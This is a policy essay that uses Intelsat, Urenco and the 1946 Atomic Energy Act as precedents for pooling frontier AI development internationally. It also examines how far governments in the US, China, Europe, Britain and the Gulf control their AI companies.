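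According to Broadcasting Telecasting (1962), AT&T urged senators in March to let only the ten international carriers own the system, saying it could start sooner that way, and denied any intention of dominating the others. Katzenbach replied that it would be "unconscionable" to give a few companies a monopoly that the public had paid so much to develop. AT&T also argued that the owners needed technical expertise, but another official, Edward Welsh, pointed out that many of AT&T's own two million shareholders were not communications experts.

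President Kennedy then asked Katzenbach to have lunch with Kerr, who suggested that the carriers own half of the new company and the public the other half. Kerr persuaded Katzenbach by arguing that if the carriers had no money in the project, they would take no interest in it and would not buy capacity on the satellites. Ted Westfall, an executive at the carrier ITT, similarly said in an interview for the COMSAT History Project that the new company would have no customers unless AT&T and the other carriers diverted traffic to it.

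Kerr had AT&T's general counsel, Horace Moulton, work out the wording of several provisions with Katzenbach. Moulton said in Seavey's *Interview with Horace Moulton* (1985) that AT&T would have preferred to have the satellites but that this was obviously not feasible. Katzenbach remembered Kerr forcing the compromise on the company. Both men were speaking more than twenty years later, but both recalled that AT&T failed to get sole ownership and then helped write the alternative.

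A group of liberal senators, including Kefauver and Wayne Morse of Oregon, called the compromise a giveaway to AT&T and held up the Senate for seven days, according to Time's *Silence in the Senate*. Bernard Fensterwald, who helped organize them, said in Seavey's *Interview with Bernard Fensterwald* (1985) that they especially resented handing over about $2 billion of public research. The Senate voted 63–27 to end the debate on August 14, 1962, according to its *Cloture Motions*. It had last cut off a debate this way in 1927. On August 15, the Senate voted 73–13 to set aside Morse's proposal for a government-owned system, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > Senate > Vote 327*.

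### What the carriers received

The new company became known as Comsat. Under the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, it would operate for profit and "not be an agency or establishment of the United States Government". The act reserved half of Comsat's shares for carriers, and no other shareholder could own more than 10%. Carriers elected six directors, the other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, a rule that mainly limited AT&T.

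Comsat had to notify the State Department whenever it began business negotiations abroad, and the president could supervise its relationships with foreign governments and companies. Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > Senate > Vote 315* shows that senators had rejected, by 56–19, a stricter rule under which the State Department would have conducted or supervised every foreign agreement. If Comsat acted against the law's purposes, the attorney general could ask a court to stop it. The US government could therefore promise other countries Comsat's participation with some confidence. Comsat had no earlier business to protect, since Congress had created it to join an international system.

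AT&T bought somewhat more than $50 million of the $200 million in shares that Comsat sold in 1964 and chose three directors, but these did not give it control of the technology. Comsat turned down a joint offer from AT&T and RCA and ordered its first satellite from Hughes. The Hughes satellite flew in a geosynchronous orbit, which matches the Earth's rotation, so a few such satellites could do the work of dozens in lower orbits.

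But AT&T was also Comsat's largest potential customer, and its undersea cables competed with the satellites. The first satellite, Early Bird, launched in April 1965 and could carry roughly 250 telephone circuits, of which AT&T rented only 60. Whalen writes that Early Bird offered almost ten times the capacity of the cables at nearly a tenth of the price. Moulton suggested that AT&T had doubted the sound quality, but insisted that its directors supported Comsat throughout. AT&T also favored dividing traffic about equally between satellites and cables, as the Defense Department did for security reasons. It is hard to tell from this how much AT&T held Comsat back. By 1973 the FCC was requiring AT&T to sell its Comsat shares, according to COMSAT News (1973).

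### One agreement for states and another for operators

The agreements that created Intelsat in August 1964 had to combine governments with a private American company, because the state ran the telephone service in most other countries. There were two agreements, both printed in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Governments signed the first, which set out the project's aims and voting rules. Each government then either signed the second, which covered payments and contracts, or designated "a communications entity, public or private" to sign it. Each country's own law governed relations between the government and its operator.

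AT&T helped bring in the foreign telephone authorities, which already co-owned cables with it. Moulton had heard that a colleague, Jim Dingman, told them at a meeting in Germany that the Americans would build the system without them if they were not interested.

Each operator paid a share of the construction costs, which the agreement estimated at $200 million, and held the same share of the satellites and the votes.

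| Country | Operator that signed | Share of costs and votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Comsat, a private company | 61.0% |
| Britain | The Postmaster General | 8.4% |
| France | The government | 6.1% |
| West Germany | The federal post office | 6.1% |
| Canada | Canadian Overseas Telecommunication Corporation | 3.75% |
| Australia | Overseas Telecommunications Commission | 2.75% |
| Japan | Kokusai Denshin Denwa, a company | 2.0% |
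| Twelve others | Mostly government bodies | 9.9% |

Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. Comsat's share could therefore never fall below 83% of its original 61%, or 50.6%. But a majority was not enough for the most important decisions, such as the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts. These needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's votes. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, 8.5 extra points were enough for some of these decisions. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 points at the start, so with their help Comsat could outvote all of Europe on those decisions.

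Partners also received technology. Each operator had royalty-free use of inventions made under Intelsat's contracts for the shared satellites. If a contractor had built its own earlier inventions into the work, Intelsat would try to secure the right to use them on fair terms. The agreement excluded rockets, which have military uses.

An AI agreement could make a similar distinction, with partners sharing the models and methods the project produced and paying for the companies' older methods when needed. The older methods would be much harder to include, however, because AI companies depend on keeping them secret, whereas a patented satellite part is already public.

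### How the United States gave up its majority

European governments accepted American control because they had no comparable satellites or rockets. In return, the United States agreed to negotiate permanent arrangements later, when Europe's position would probably be stronger. The permanent arrangements took effect in February 1973. Under the permanent agreement of INTELSAT (1971), each operator contributed capital and received returns roughly in proportion to its share of the satellites' total use.

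Votes also depended on use, but no member of the board of governors could cast more than 40% of them. If Comsat accounted for half of all use and the board had 21 members, Comsat would cast 40% of the votes and the other 20 governors would each receive an extra half a percentage point. Important decisions normally needed two thirds of the votes, so Comsat could often block them. But a proposal also passed if all but three governors supported it, regardless of their shares, so Comsat needed three other governors to oppose a proposal with it to be sure of blocking it.

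The permanent agreement also created an assembly in which each state had one vote, though mainly to consider general policy. Intelsat took over management of the system from Comsat by 1979.

Intelsat then lost its special position. President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with it in 1984, and the first fiber-optic cable crossed the Atlantic in 1988. The end of the Cold War removed much of the American political interest in Intelsat. The Senate Commerce Committee (1999) cited extraordinary changes in technology and markets when it recommended a bill to promote privatization. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

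### Intelsat as a model for AI

Forethought proposes Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence. Its main argument is that Intelsat shared a commercially and strategically important technology, and that the United States and its allies both did better than if the Americans had acted alone. Intelsat was set up only two years after Congress passed the 1962 act. Forethought suggests starting with a few allies and an interim agreement, and perhaps admitting other countries later with less access to the technology. It takes no position on whether such a project is desirable.

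The designated operator may be the most useful part of the arrangement. The United States could name a private company, Britain could name a government laboratory, and both could take part under the same treaty. Congress could also charter an AI version of Comsat and let the frontier companies buy half the shares. But owning shares in Comsat did not require AT&T to give up its cables, and OpenAI and Google could likewise keep selling rival models.

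Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a later proposal that draws heavily on Intelsat, proposes that the project have a monopoly on developing AGI. Intelsat offers less guidance on how to establish that monopoly. Its members agreed to build a single global satellite system, and from 1965 a presidential directive barred launches of rival communications satellites in the United States, according to Forethought. But these measures kept companies out of a business that was only beginning, whereas a monopoly on AGI would require companies to stop work they are already doing.

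### Urenco: private shareholders and state secrets

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to concentrate the type of uranium that reactors need, and it can also produce material for bombs. Public bodies did most of the early research in Britain and the Netherlands. In West Germany, the private company Degussa had worked on centrifuges, but the government made the research secret in 1960 at American request and later moved it to a state-funded company. The three governments therefore controlled the technology before anyone had a commercial centrifuge business.

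The treaty leaves commercial operations to Urenco, a company founded in 1971 that builds enrichment plants and sells enrichment services to electricity companies. The three governments supervise it through a joint committee that deals with secrecy, safeguards against military use and transfers of centrifuge technology to other countries. The committee decides unanimously, so each government has a veto over where the technology goes.

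The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and two German energy companies, E.ON and RWE, share the remaining third. The private owners receive profits but cannot freely sell the technology or their own shares. E.ON and RWE were looking for a buyer by the early 2010s. A sale needed the governments' approval, and a decade later they still owned the shares.

Urenco can also share its product without sharing the technology. Its plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010 under a separate treaty with the United States, uses centrifuges made in Europe, but the plant's staff do not receive the designs needed to manufacture them. A sealed copy of an AI model in an allied data center would similarly let the ally use the model without receiving the technology behind it.

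The secrecy rules failed badly in the 1970s. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor on the centrifuge program from 1972 to 1975. He took home designs and supplier names, which Pakistan used to build centrifuges for its nuclear weapons program. Pakistan still needed years to get the machines built and working. A thief could use a stolen AI model much sooner, so a similar project for AI would need much stricter security than Urenco had for centrifuges.

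### The atomic monopoly of 1946

The American government had paid for nearly all of the country's atomic industry by the end of the Second World War, so it did not have to buy it. Contractors such as DuPont had built and run plants that the government owned. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put these plants under a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. It also made the government the only owner of fissionable material, such as plutonium, and of almost every facility that could produce it in quantity.

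People who lost property under the act could claim just compensation. The act revoked patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and banned new ones. A board decided what the government owed. In the 1930s, the physicist Enrico Fermi and several Italian colleagues patented a way of slowing neutrons, which the wartime project later used to make plutonium. The government paid $300,000 for the patent in 1953, about 0.015% of the wartime project's roughly $2 billion cost. Compensating an AI developer's shareholders would also mean paying for a company and its customers, which the inventors did not have.

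The act also controlled information, no matter who had discovered it. A private scientist's new idea about making fissionable material could be secret as soon as it was written down. Companies continued to work as contractors. Union Carbide, for example, ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In 1954, Congress allowed companies to own reactors under licence because it wanted private money for nuclear power.

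British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war. Most members of Congress didn't know about this agreement. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prohibited exchanging nuclear information with other countries, even about industrial uses, until Congress found that effective international safeguards existed. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and the two countries did not resume close nuclear cooperation until 1958. Britain lost access because the act overrode the president's promise, even though the American government owned almost everything it had promised to share and needed no company's consent.

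### The Baruch Plan

While Congress was debating the 1946 act, the United States proposed international ownership of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to a United Nations commission in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, inspect the rest and license harmless uses. The United States would give up its bombs once the system worked, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

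The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and it objected to the inspections and the loss of its veto. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not succeed without Soviet agreement.

Private ownership had little to do with this failure, because the American government already owned the plants and bombs. Governments had also shown that they could remove a private owner when an allied project needed its assets. In 1944 Canada nationalized Eldorado, the company that mined and refined uranium for the Manhattan Project, and compensated its shareholders. But Eldorado was a small mining company, and its main customers were governments at war.

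### The three cases compared

| | Intelsat | Urenco | Atomic Energy Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owned the technology beforehand | AT&T, Hughes and the US government, which alone had the rockets | Mostly public bodies in the three countries | The US government, apart from some private patents |
| What companies were given | Half of Comsat's shares, six of its 15 directors and supply contracts | For the German companies, a third of the shares and profits | Contracts to run plants; compensation for patents and materials |
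| Who could commit what | Governments committed to the rules; operators committed money | Governments control secrets and exports; Urenco sells enrichment | The government owned nearly everything, but Congress restricted sharing |
| What partners received | Satellite service, returns, votes and use of new inventions | Enriched uranium, profits and joint control of the technology | Very little until the 1950s |

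### How frontier AI differs

Comsat raised $200 million in 1964, about $2 billion in today's money by Forethought's estimate. Annual capital spending on AI is close to $1 trillion, about 500 times as much. In 1962, Congress could decide who would own the satellite business before most of the investment was made. An AI project would have to negotiate with existing private investors or compensate them.

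AI companies also earn civilian revenue from the technology a project would want to share. AT&T earned its money from telephones and cables, not satellites. The centrifuge had no commercial customers when the Treaty of Almelo was signed, and in 1946 nobody was selling atomic power. Anthropic, by contrast, took in nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Kerr could win AT&T's cooperation with half of a business that did not exist yet, but Anthropic's owners would weigh any such offer against their existing business.

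AT&T was so dominant that Kerr could settle disputed clauses by calling its lawyer into his office. An agreement covering American frontier AI would also involve more firms, including at least five developers and the cloud companies that supply some of them. Competition might lead the weaker companies to join, but it also gives each company a reason to stay out while the others join, because it could keep selling its own models without sharing anything.

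AI is also moving faster than these institutions did. Kennedy publicly committed the United States to a global satellite system in May 1961. The Intelsat agreements came more than three years later, the first satellite almost four years later, and global coverage in 1969. The physical work took much of that time, whereas a project that received finished model weights could start using them within days. But if negotiating an AI treaty took three years, the treaty would have to promise access to future models too, as the Intelsat agreements did for inventions made under Intelsat's contracts.

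Forethought suggests that governments may become more involved in AI as its costs, risks and military importance grow. In 1962, however, the US government already had something AT&T could not do without, NASA's rockets. The closest equivalent today is the supply of advanced chips. The government does not own that supply, but a licensing law like the one Belfield describes could require companies to join a shared project to get chips.

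## Is private ownership a smaller obstacle outside the United States?

Private companies also built most of China's leading AI, but Beijing can restrict them in ways that Washington cannot. Europe has little frontier AI, public or private, for its governments to commit. The Gulf states own much of their AI industry, but it runs on American chips supplied under US conditions.

### Ownership and effective control

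A government needs effective control of its companies to keep a promise about them. Effective control is the practical ability to make a company do something or stop doing it, and ownership is only one way to get it. Owners hold a company's shares, receive its profits and usually vote on its largest decisions. But a regulator that can close a factory has some effective control without owning any shares, while a pension fund that owns 5% of the factory has almost none.

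### Who owns China's developers

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are private technology groups that train their own models. *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by WireScreen, which sells Chinese ownership data, traced the shareholders of the five leading start-ups in August 2026. None of the five start-ups began as a state-owned company.

| Start-up | Founders' position | Government holdings |
|---|---|---|
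| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng holds 81.6% | 0.28%, through a national AI fund |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% | 18.1%, spread over 18 public bodies |
| StepFun | Unclear after a restructuring in April 2026 | Shanghai state funds, size unclear |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie holds under a quarter of the shares but controls the votes | No figure given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Eight allied shareholders hold 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |

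Government money reaches Moonshot through investment funds, and none of the 18 bodies appears among its direct shareholders. The national pension fund has the largest holding, 7.4%, and the city of Yangzhou has 1%. Fund managers usually vote the shares their funds hold, so these figures are better evidence of where Moonshot's money came from than of who can give it orders.

DeepSeek first took outside money in June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, all investors except the national AI fund had to join a partnership managed by Liang, DeepSeek's founder, without votes and with their money locked in for five years. The national AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. The South China Morning Post found that Liang was the largest backer, with about 20 billion yuan. The state therefore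 has a vote at DeepSeek but cannot outvote its founder. Sacra, a research firm, cites a report of another round in October, which may have changed these shares.

### Party committees and special shares

Beijing can also influence companies from the inside. Chinese company law requires firms to let Communist Party members organize at work. Kai von Carnap, a researcher at the University of Trier, cites an official count of 1.6 million party cells in private companies by 2023 and expert estimates that nearly every technology company has one. The cells check that the company obeys regulations, teach ideology and watch for disloyalty, and some influence executives' decisions. A cell could pass on an order to join a shared project and report whether managers were carrying it out. Outsiders can't easily tell how often cells interfere in AI research.

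The state also holds golden shares in some internet companies. Sayari's *China’s Use of Golden Shares* (2024) traces them to a 2017 order from the internet regulator to online news services. In 2021, a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and named one of its three directors. Sayari, which sells data on corporate ownership, says such stakes at Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent give the party a veto over strategic decisions. But the state introduced them mainly to control what people read and watch, and a director who can block a news feature may have little influence over how engineers train a model.

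### Keeping people and companies at home

Beijing's most visible controls in 2026 restricted travel abroad. By May, some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to leave the country, according to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). China had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and managers of state companies. The Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026) reported in *怕都跑去美國？* that officials extended the restrictions to the spouses and children of some executives in September. New national rules that took effect the same month also allow exit bans on people who break technology export law.

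These limits weaken the threat to leave that gives American researchers so much influence. A DeepSeek engineer can still resign, but may not be able to take a job in California. The limits could also drive away the people they are meant to keep, because ambitious engineers may move abroad before officials consider them important. A shared laboratory outside China would need exemptions for its Chinese staff, and Beijing could withdraw those exemptions at any time.

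The start-up Manus tried to leave China altogether. Its parent company, founded in 2022, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan and launched an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. In the summer of 2025, Manus became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it that December for $2 billion.

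In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered the parties to cancel Meta's purchase of Manus, as Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reported. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the decision was a single sentence with no explanation, and that it referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular legal entity. Moving the company's registration to Singapore therefore gave it no protection. The authorities had reportedly also barred two of its founders from leaving China. By August Meta was unwinding the purchase and Manus was returning to independent operation.

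Beijing thus reversed a completed sale between a Singapore company and an American one. But it took four months to issue the order, and Meta's engineers could have learned a good deal in that time, which the order can't undo. Manus also built its product largely on other companies' models, so its sale was a smaller loss for China than the sale of DeepSeek would be.

China may also restrict overseas access to its top AI models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) describes meetings in which officials discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offense. As of July, it was unclear whether either proposal would become law.

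### Deciding which chips companies buy

Chinese developers want more American chips than their own government allows. In July 2026, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some of Nvidia's H200 chips if they applied and stated how many they wanted and why, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that officials were considering a total below 200,000, less than half of what the companies had asked for. The companies could use the chips only for training and had to use Chinese chips to serve customers, according to *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026).

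An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so the whole allowance would equal about a ninth of the computing power OpenAI was using in December 2025. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of the chips each company could buy under its American licence had to stay outside mainland China.

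Some companies got around the shortage by renting computing power abroad, where Beijing has less control over it. In November, the United States restricted remote access through data centers in third countries. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports Alibaba's warning that the new rules could affect its data center plans abroad. The restrictions may have made Chinese developers more dependent on chips that Beijing can allocate, which would make it easier for Beijing to commit them to a shared project.

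### What Beijing could promise

China could probably keep a promise to halt large training runs on its territory. It can deny companies chips, keep their staff in the country and pass on orders through party committees. It could also make a company give foreign testers access to its models.

Handing over model weights would meet fewer legal obstacles in China than in the United States. The Chinese constitution requires compensation when the state takes private property, but courts answer to the Communist Party, so a founder could not count on a judge to stop the transfer. Foreign investors might object more effectively. Most of the five start-ups were set up under holding companies abroad, often in the Cayman Islands, although StepFun dismantled its offshore structure in April 2026. Chinese developers have already published some of their weights, so a partner would gain little from a pledge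 to share those and would want the unreleased models and the methods behind them.

Beijing would have more trouble promising that the research would be good. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that China can compel cooperation more easily than the United States can, but that a seized lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state computing. The essay calls the Chinese approach "state steering" and predicts formal nationalization only if a company became indispensable and unmanageable, or in a crisis such as a war over Taiwan. This seems right, since officials who can already choose a company's chips and approve its founders' travel gain little from owning its shares.

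China's controls also mostly keep AI from leaving the country, while a shared project would require exporting some of it. Beijing can waive its own rules more easily than an American president can change a statute. But it adopted those rules because it regards AI as a strategic asset, which is a reason to doubt that it would share its best models at all.

### Europe has less to commit

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the European Union's best-known developer of general-purpose models. It is private, and American venture capital supplied most of its early funding. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder in a deal that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. France's public investment bank has a small stake, and the French government can block some foreign takeovers of AI companies.

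At that price, France could have bought Mistral for about a quarter of its annual defense budget, while buying three American developers would cost more than three and a half times the annual US defense budget. Mistral's low price reflects how little frontier capability France would gain. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues noted in *CERN for AI*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations, that the best European model ranked only 11th in a popular user-voted comparison in 2024.

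Europe is also short of computing power. In 2024, the eight supercomputers of EuroHPC, the EU's joint computing program, had about 32,000 AI chips, most of them older models. Microsoft alone was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million at the time. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Public money would cover roughly a third of the capital cost, and private investors the rest. Even if each chip matched 2.5 H100s, five sites would have the equivalent of 1.25 million H100s, fewer than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

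Governments could commit only part of that capacity. The EU's share of computing time on a EuroHPC supercomputer depends on how much of the machine it pays for. If the gigafactories followed the same rule, governments could offer a shared project about a third of the time, or roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents. The private investors would decide how to use the rest.

The *CERN for AI* plan would avoid most ownership disputes by creating a new public institution to do basic research on trustworthy AI, with one central site for researchers and up to five for computing. Private companies could build products on the results and, after rigorous screening, help fund the institution. Participating governments and businesses would share the benefits. The institution could contribute its models to a wider project with like-minded countries outside the EU without permission from companies such as Mistral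 or Google, as long as its contracts gave private funders no exclusive rights.

Juijn and colleagues estimated in 2024 that competitive computing would cost €30–35 billion over three years, or at most about €12 billion a year. That is roughly a quarter of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026, so a European project that spent only that much now would start well behind the leading companies. It would also struggle to keep its staff. Only 71% of AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe still work there, and more than 13% have left for the United States.

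### A London laboratory with an American owner

Britain has a frontier laboratory on its territory but cannot commit it to a pooled project. Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014 and merged it with its own AI research group in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Between those dates, the founders spent years asking for a legal structure that would give them more independence, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. If DeepMind's founders could not loosen Google's control, a government with no shares in the laboratory would be unlikely to succeed by asking.

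British law would do more to help Britain keep technology in the country than to help it obtain technology. The National Security and Investment Act of 2021 lets ministers block some company sales and transfers of technology, but it came too late to stop Google from buying DeepMind in 2014. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some of Google DeepMind's models by agreement, so Britain could offer its partners expertise in testing, but it could share the detailed results only if the company allowed it.

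Parliament could go further and nationalize Google's British subsidiary, as it nationalized aircraft makers in 1977. The state would then own the subsidiary's offices, employment contracts and whatever intellectual property it holds. But most of Google's chips are abroad, Google would still have copies of the models, and the subsidiary's researchers could transfer to California.

### State owners who depend on American chips

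Gulf governments often own all or part of their countries' AI developers. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns most of Humain, the kingdom's main AI company. In the United Arab Emirates, the state fund Mubadala owns part of G42, an AI company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi develops the Falcon family of models. If ownership were all that mattered, these states would find pooling easier than almost any others.

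But both countries need Nvidia's chips, which they can import only with American permission. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. At two and a half H100s per GB300, the two allowances total 175,000 H100-equivalents, about a tenth of what OpenAI was using a month later.

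The Gulf's largest planned computing site shows the same dependence. G42 is building Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The Emirates could offer a shared project land, electricity and a great deal of money. But they would have to satisfy the US government before letting the project use the chips, and they probably could not do so if the project included China. The November 2026 restrictions on remote access would presumably also cover a Gulf data center that rented its chips to a Chinese developer.

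Emirati funds have also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but only as minority shareholders. The Gulf governments therefore pay for their most advanced AI but mostly do not control it.

### The cases side by side

| Country | Who owns its leading AI | Its government's effective control | What it could most credibly pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Private companies | Can restrict companies and buy from them, but they can refuse and sue | Money; its own computers; a halt, after legislation |
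| China | Mostly private founders and technology groups | Strong over exports, travel and chips; weaker over the quality of research | A halt; access to models; probably weights |
| France and other EU states | Private companies, with some public computing | Ordinary regulation and screening of foreign takeovers | Money; computing time; new public research |
| Britain | An American company | Regulation and security law, but no say over research | Money; expertise in testing |
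| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Largely the state | Strong over local companies; Washington limits their chips | Money; land; electricity |

The Gulf governments own the largest share of their AI industries, but the Chinese government could commit far more to a shared project. The British government owns the smallest share and could commit the least, even though one of the world's strongest laboratories is in London.

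### Two reasons for doubt

The United States and China would have different reasons to doubt an agreement between them. China might expect American companies to refuse to comply even if it believed the president was sincere, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February 2026. The United States might be confident that Chinese companies would obey Beijing but unsure what Beijing had actually told them to do.

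American orders to AI companies tend to become public quickly. In June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, and users around the world noticed. Chinese orders can be much harder to see. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian, quoted in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), said outsiders will learn how Beijing uses its new exit rules only "after there are cases of implementation". When orders are hard to see, an official could publicly tell every developer to stop training and privately tell one to continue.

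The delay matters because, if both countries agree to stop training models above a certain size, the one that stops first could lose, for example, $10 billion for each month until the other stops.

| | China relies on the American promise | The United States relies on the Chinese promise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the promise fails | 40% | 10% |
| Months before the partner finds out | 1 | 18 |
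| Partner's loss if it fails | $10 billion | $180 billion |
| Partner's expected loss | $4 billion | $18 billion |

In this example, the American promise is four times as likely to fail, but the Chinese promise is more dangerous to rely on. The remedies also differ. A statute binding the American companies might reduce their chance of refusing to 10%, which would lower China's expected loss to $1 billion. Inspectors who could detect a Chinese violation within three months would reduce America's expected loss to $3 billion. Another Chinese law would do little to resolve doubts about secret instructions.

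Inspectors could check chips and electricity use without seeing any government orders, but checking what a country contributes is harder. An American scientist who received a Chinese model could measure how good it was but could not tell whether the company had kept a better one. Staff sometimes reveal such things, but a researcher who needs permission to travel, and whose family may need it too, has strong reasons to keep quiet. The same controls that help Beijing keep a promise make it harder for anyone else to check that it has. Stock exchange rules might help a little. Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, must disclose important events to investors, though probably not secret state orders.

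Each government may also misjudge how independent the other's companies are. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts see American developers as part of a national security project, while American analysts often treat Chinese developers as effectively nationalized. If OpenAI refused to join a shared project, Chinese officials might think the US government had arranged the refusal. If Moonshot secretly trained a forbidden model on rented chips abroad, American officials would probably blame the Chinese government, even if it hadn't known.

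## Is private ownership the main obstacle, and should it be removed?

American and Chinese leaders met twice in the fall of 2026 and discussed AI both times, but neither government publicly proposed a shared project, so the companies had no such plan to block. Private ownership would make pooling much harder if governments wanted it, but so far the first obstacle has been the governments' own reluctance.

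### What Washington and Beijing talked about

The US and Chinese governments already distrusted each other over AI in the spring. In a memo described in Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. Trump's visit to Beijing in May led to new channels for dialogue, but the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much would come of them.

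Xi's visit to Washington in late September produced a little more. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the governments agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

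Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on security risks. China's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

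Neither a hotline nor a rule for armies requires anyone to share model weights, so company owners had little reason to object. Bessent also said that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that sees its companies' lead as a defense would be unlikely to share their technology with China even if it owned them. Xi asked for more cooperation than Trump did, but on rules rather than technology. Chinese officials have also discussed restricting foreign access to China's best models.

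These talks are a harsh test because two rivals are the least likely partners for a shared project. America's treatment of its allies is a fairer test. In 1946 Congress stopped sharing atomic technology with Britain, although the government owned nearly all of it. Washington's June 2026 order to Anthropic shut out foreigners, including citizens of allied countries. The public "partnership" with AI companies that Trump talked about that month meant payments to Americans, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

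### How companies influence what governments want

Companies could still be the main obstacle if they are the reason governments are reluctant. Journalist Spencer Ackerman's *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* (Forever Wars, late 2025) argues that technology investors presented AI as a matter of national survival because this helped them win public money. Officials who accept the investors' view will see a shared project as giving away an advantage. The industry's election spending gives politicians another reason to listen to it.

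Companies also decide when governments have to react, through what they release and announce. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, recounts that proposals for drastic government control followed the release of ChatGPT, and again followed Anthropic's warning that its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. Officials depend on the developers to explain what a new model can do.

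It is hard to measure how much companies contribute to governments' reluctance to pool AI development. Congress refused to share atomic secrets in 1946, when no AI industry existed. Export controls are mixed evidence because they reduce the chipmaker Nvidia's sales, but Anthropic supports them. The clearest evidence against blaming companies is that some have publicly asked for more international oversight than their government wants. At a summit in India in early 2026, Altman and Hassabis called for a body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and Amodei called for limits with enforcement. Trump rejected global rules in November. However, none of the executives offered to give up ownership, and they risked little by asking for oversight if they expected Washington to refuse.

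### If Washington decided to pool

If a president and Congress passed a law to pool frontier AI with several allies, the difficulties that followed would show whether private ownership was the larger obstacle.

| After the vote | If companies are the main obstacle | If governments are the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Owners try to stop the transfer | Owners argue mainly about the price |
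| Staff | Many researchers resign | Most stay, but foreign colleagues wait for security clearances |
| What allies receive | Late or second-best models | Good models to use, with the weights kept in America |
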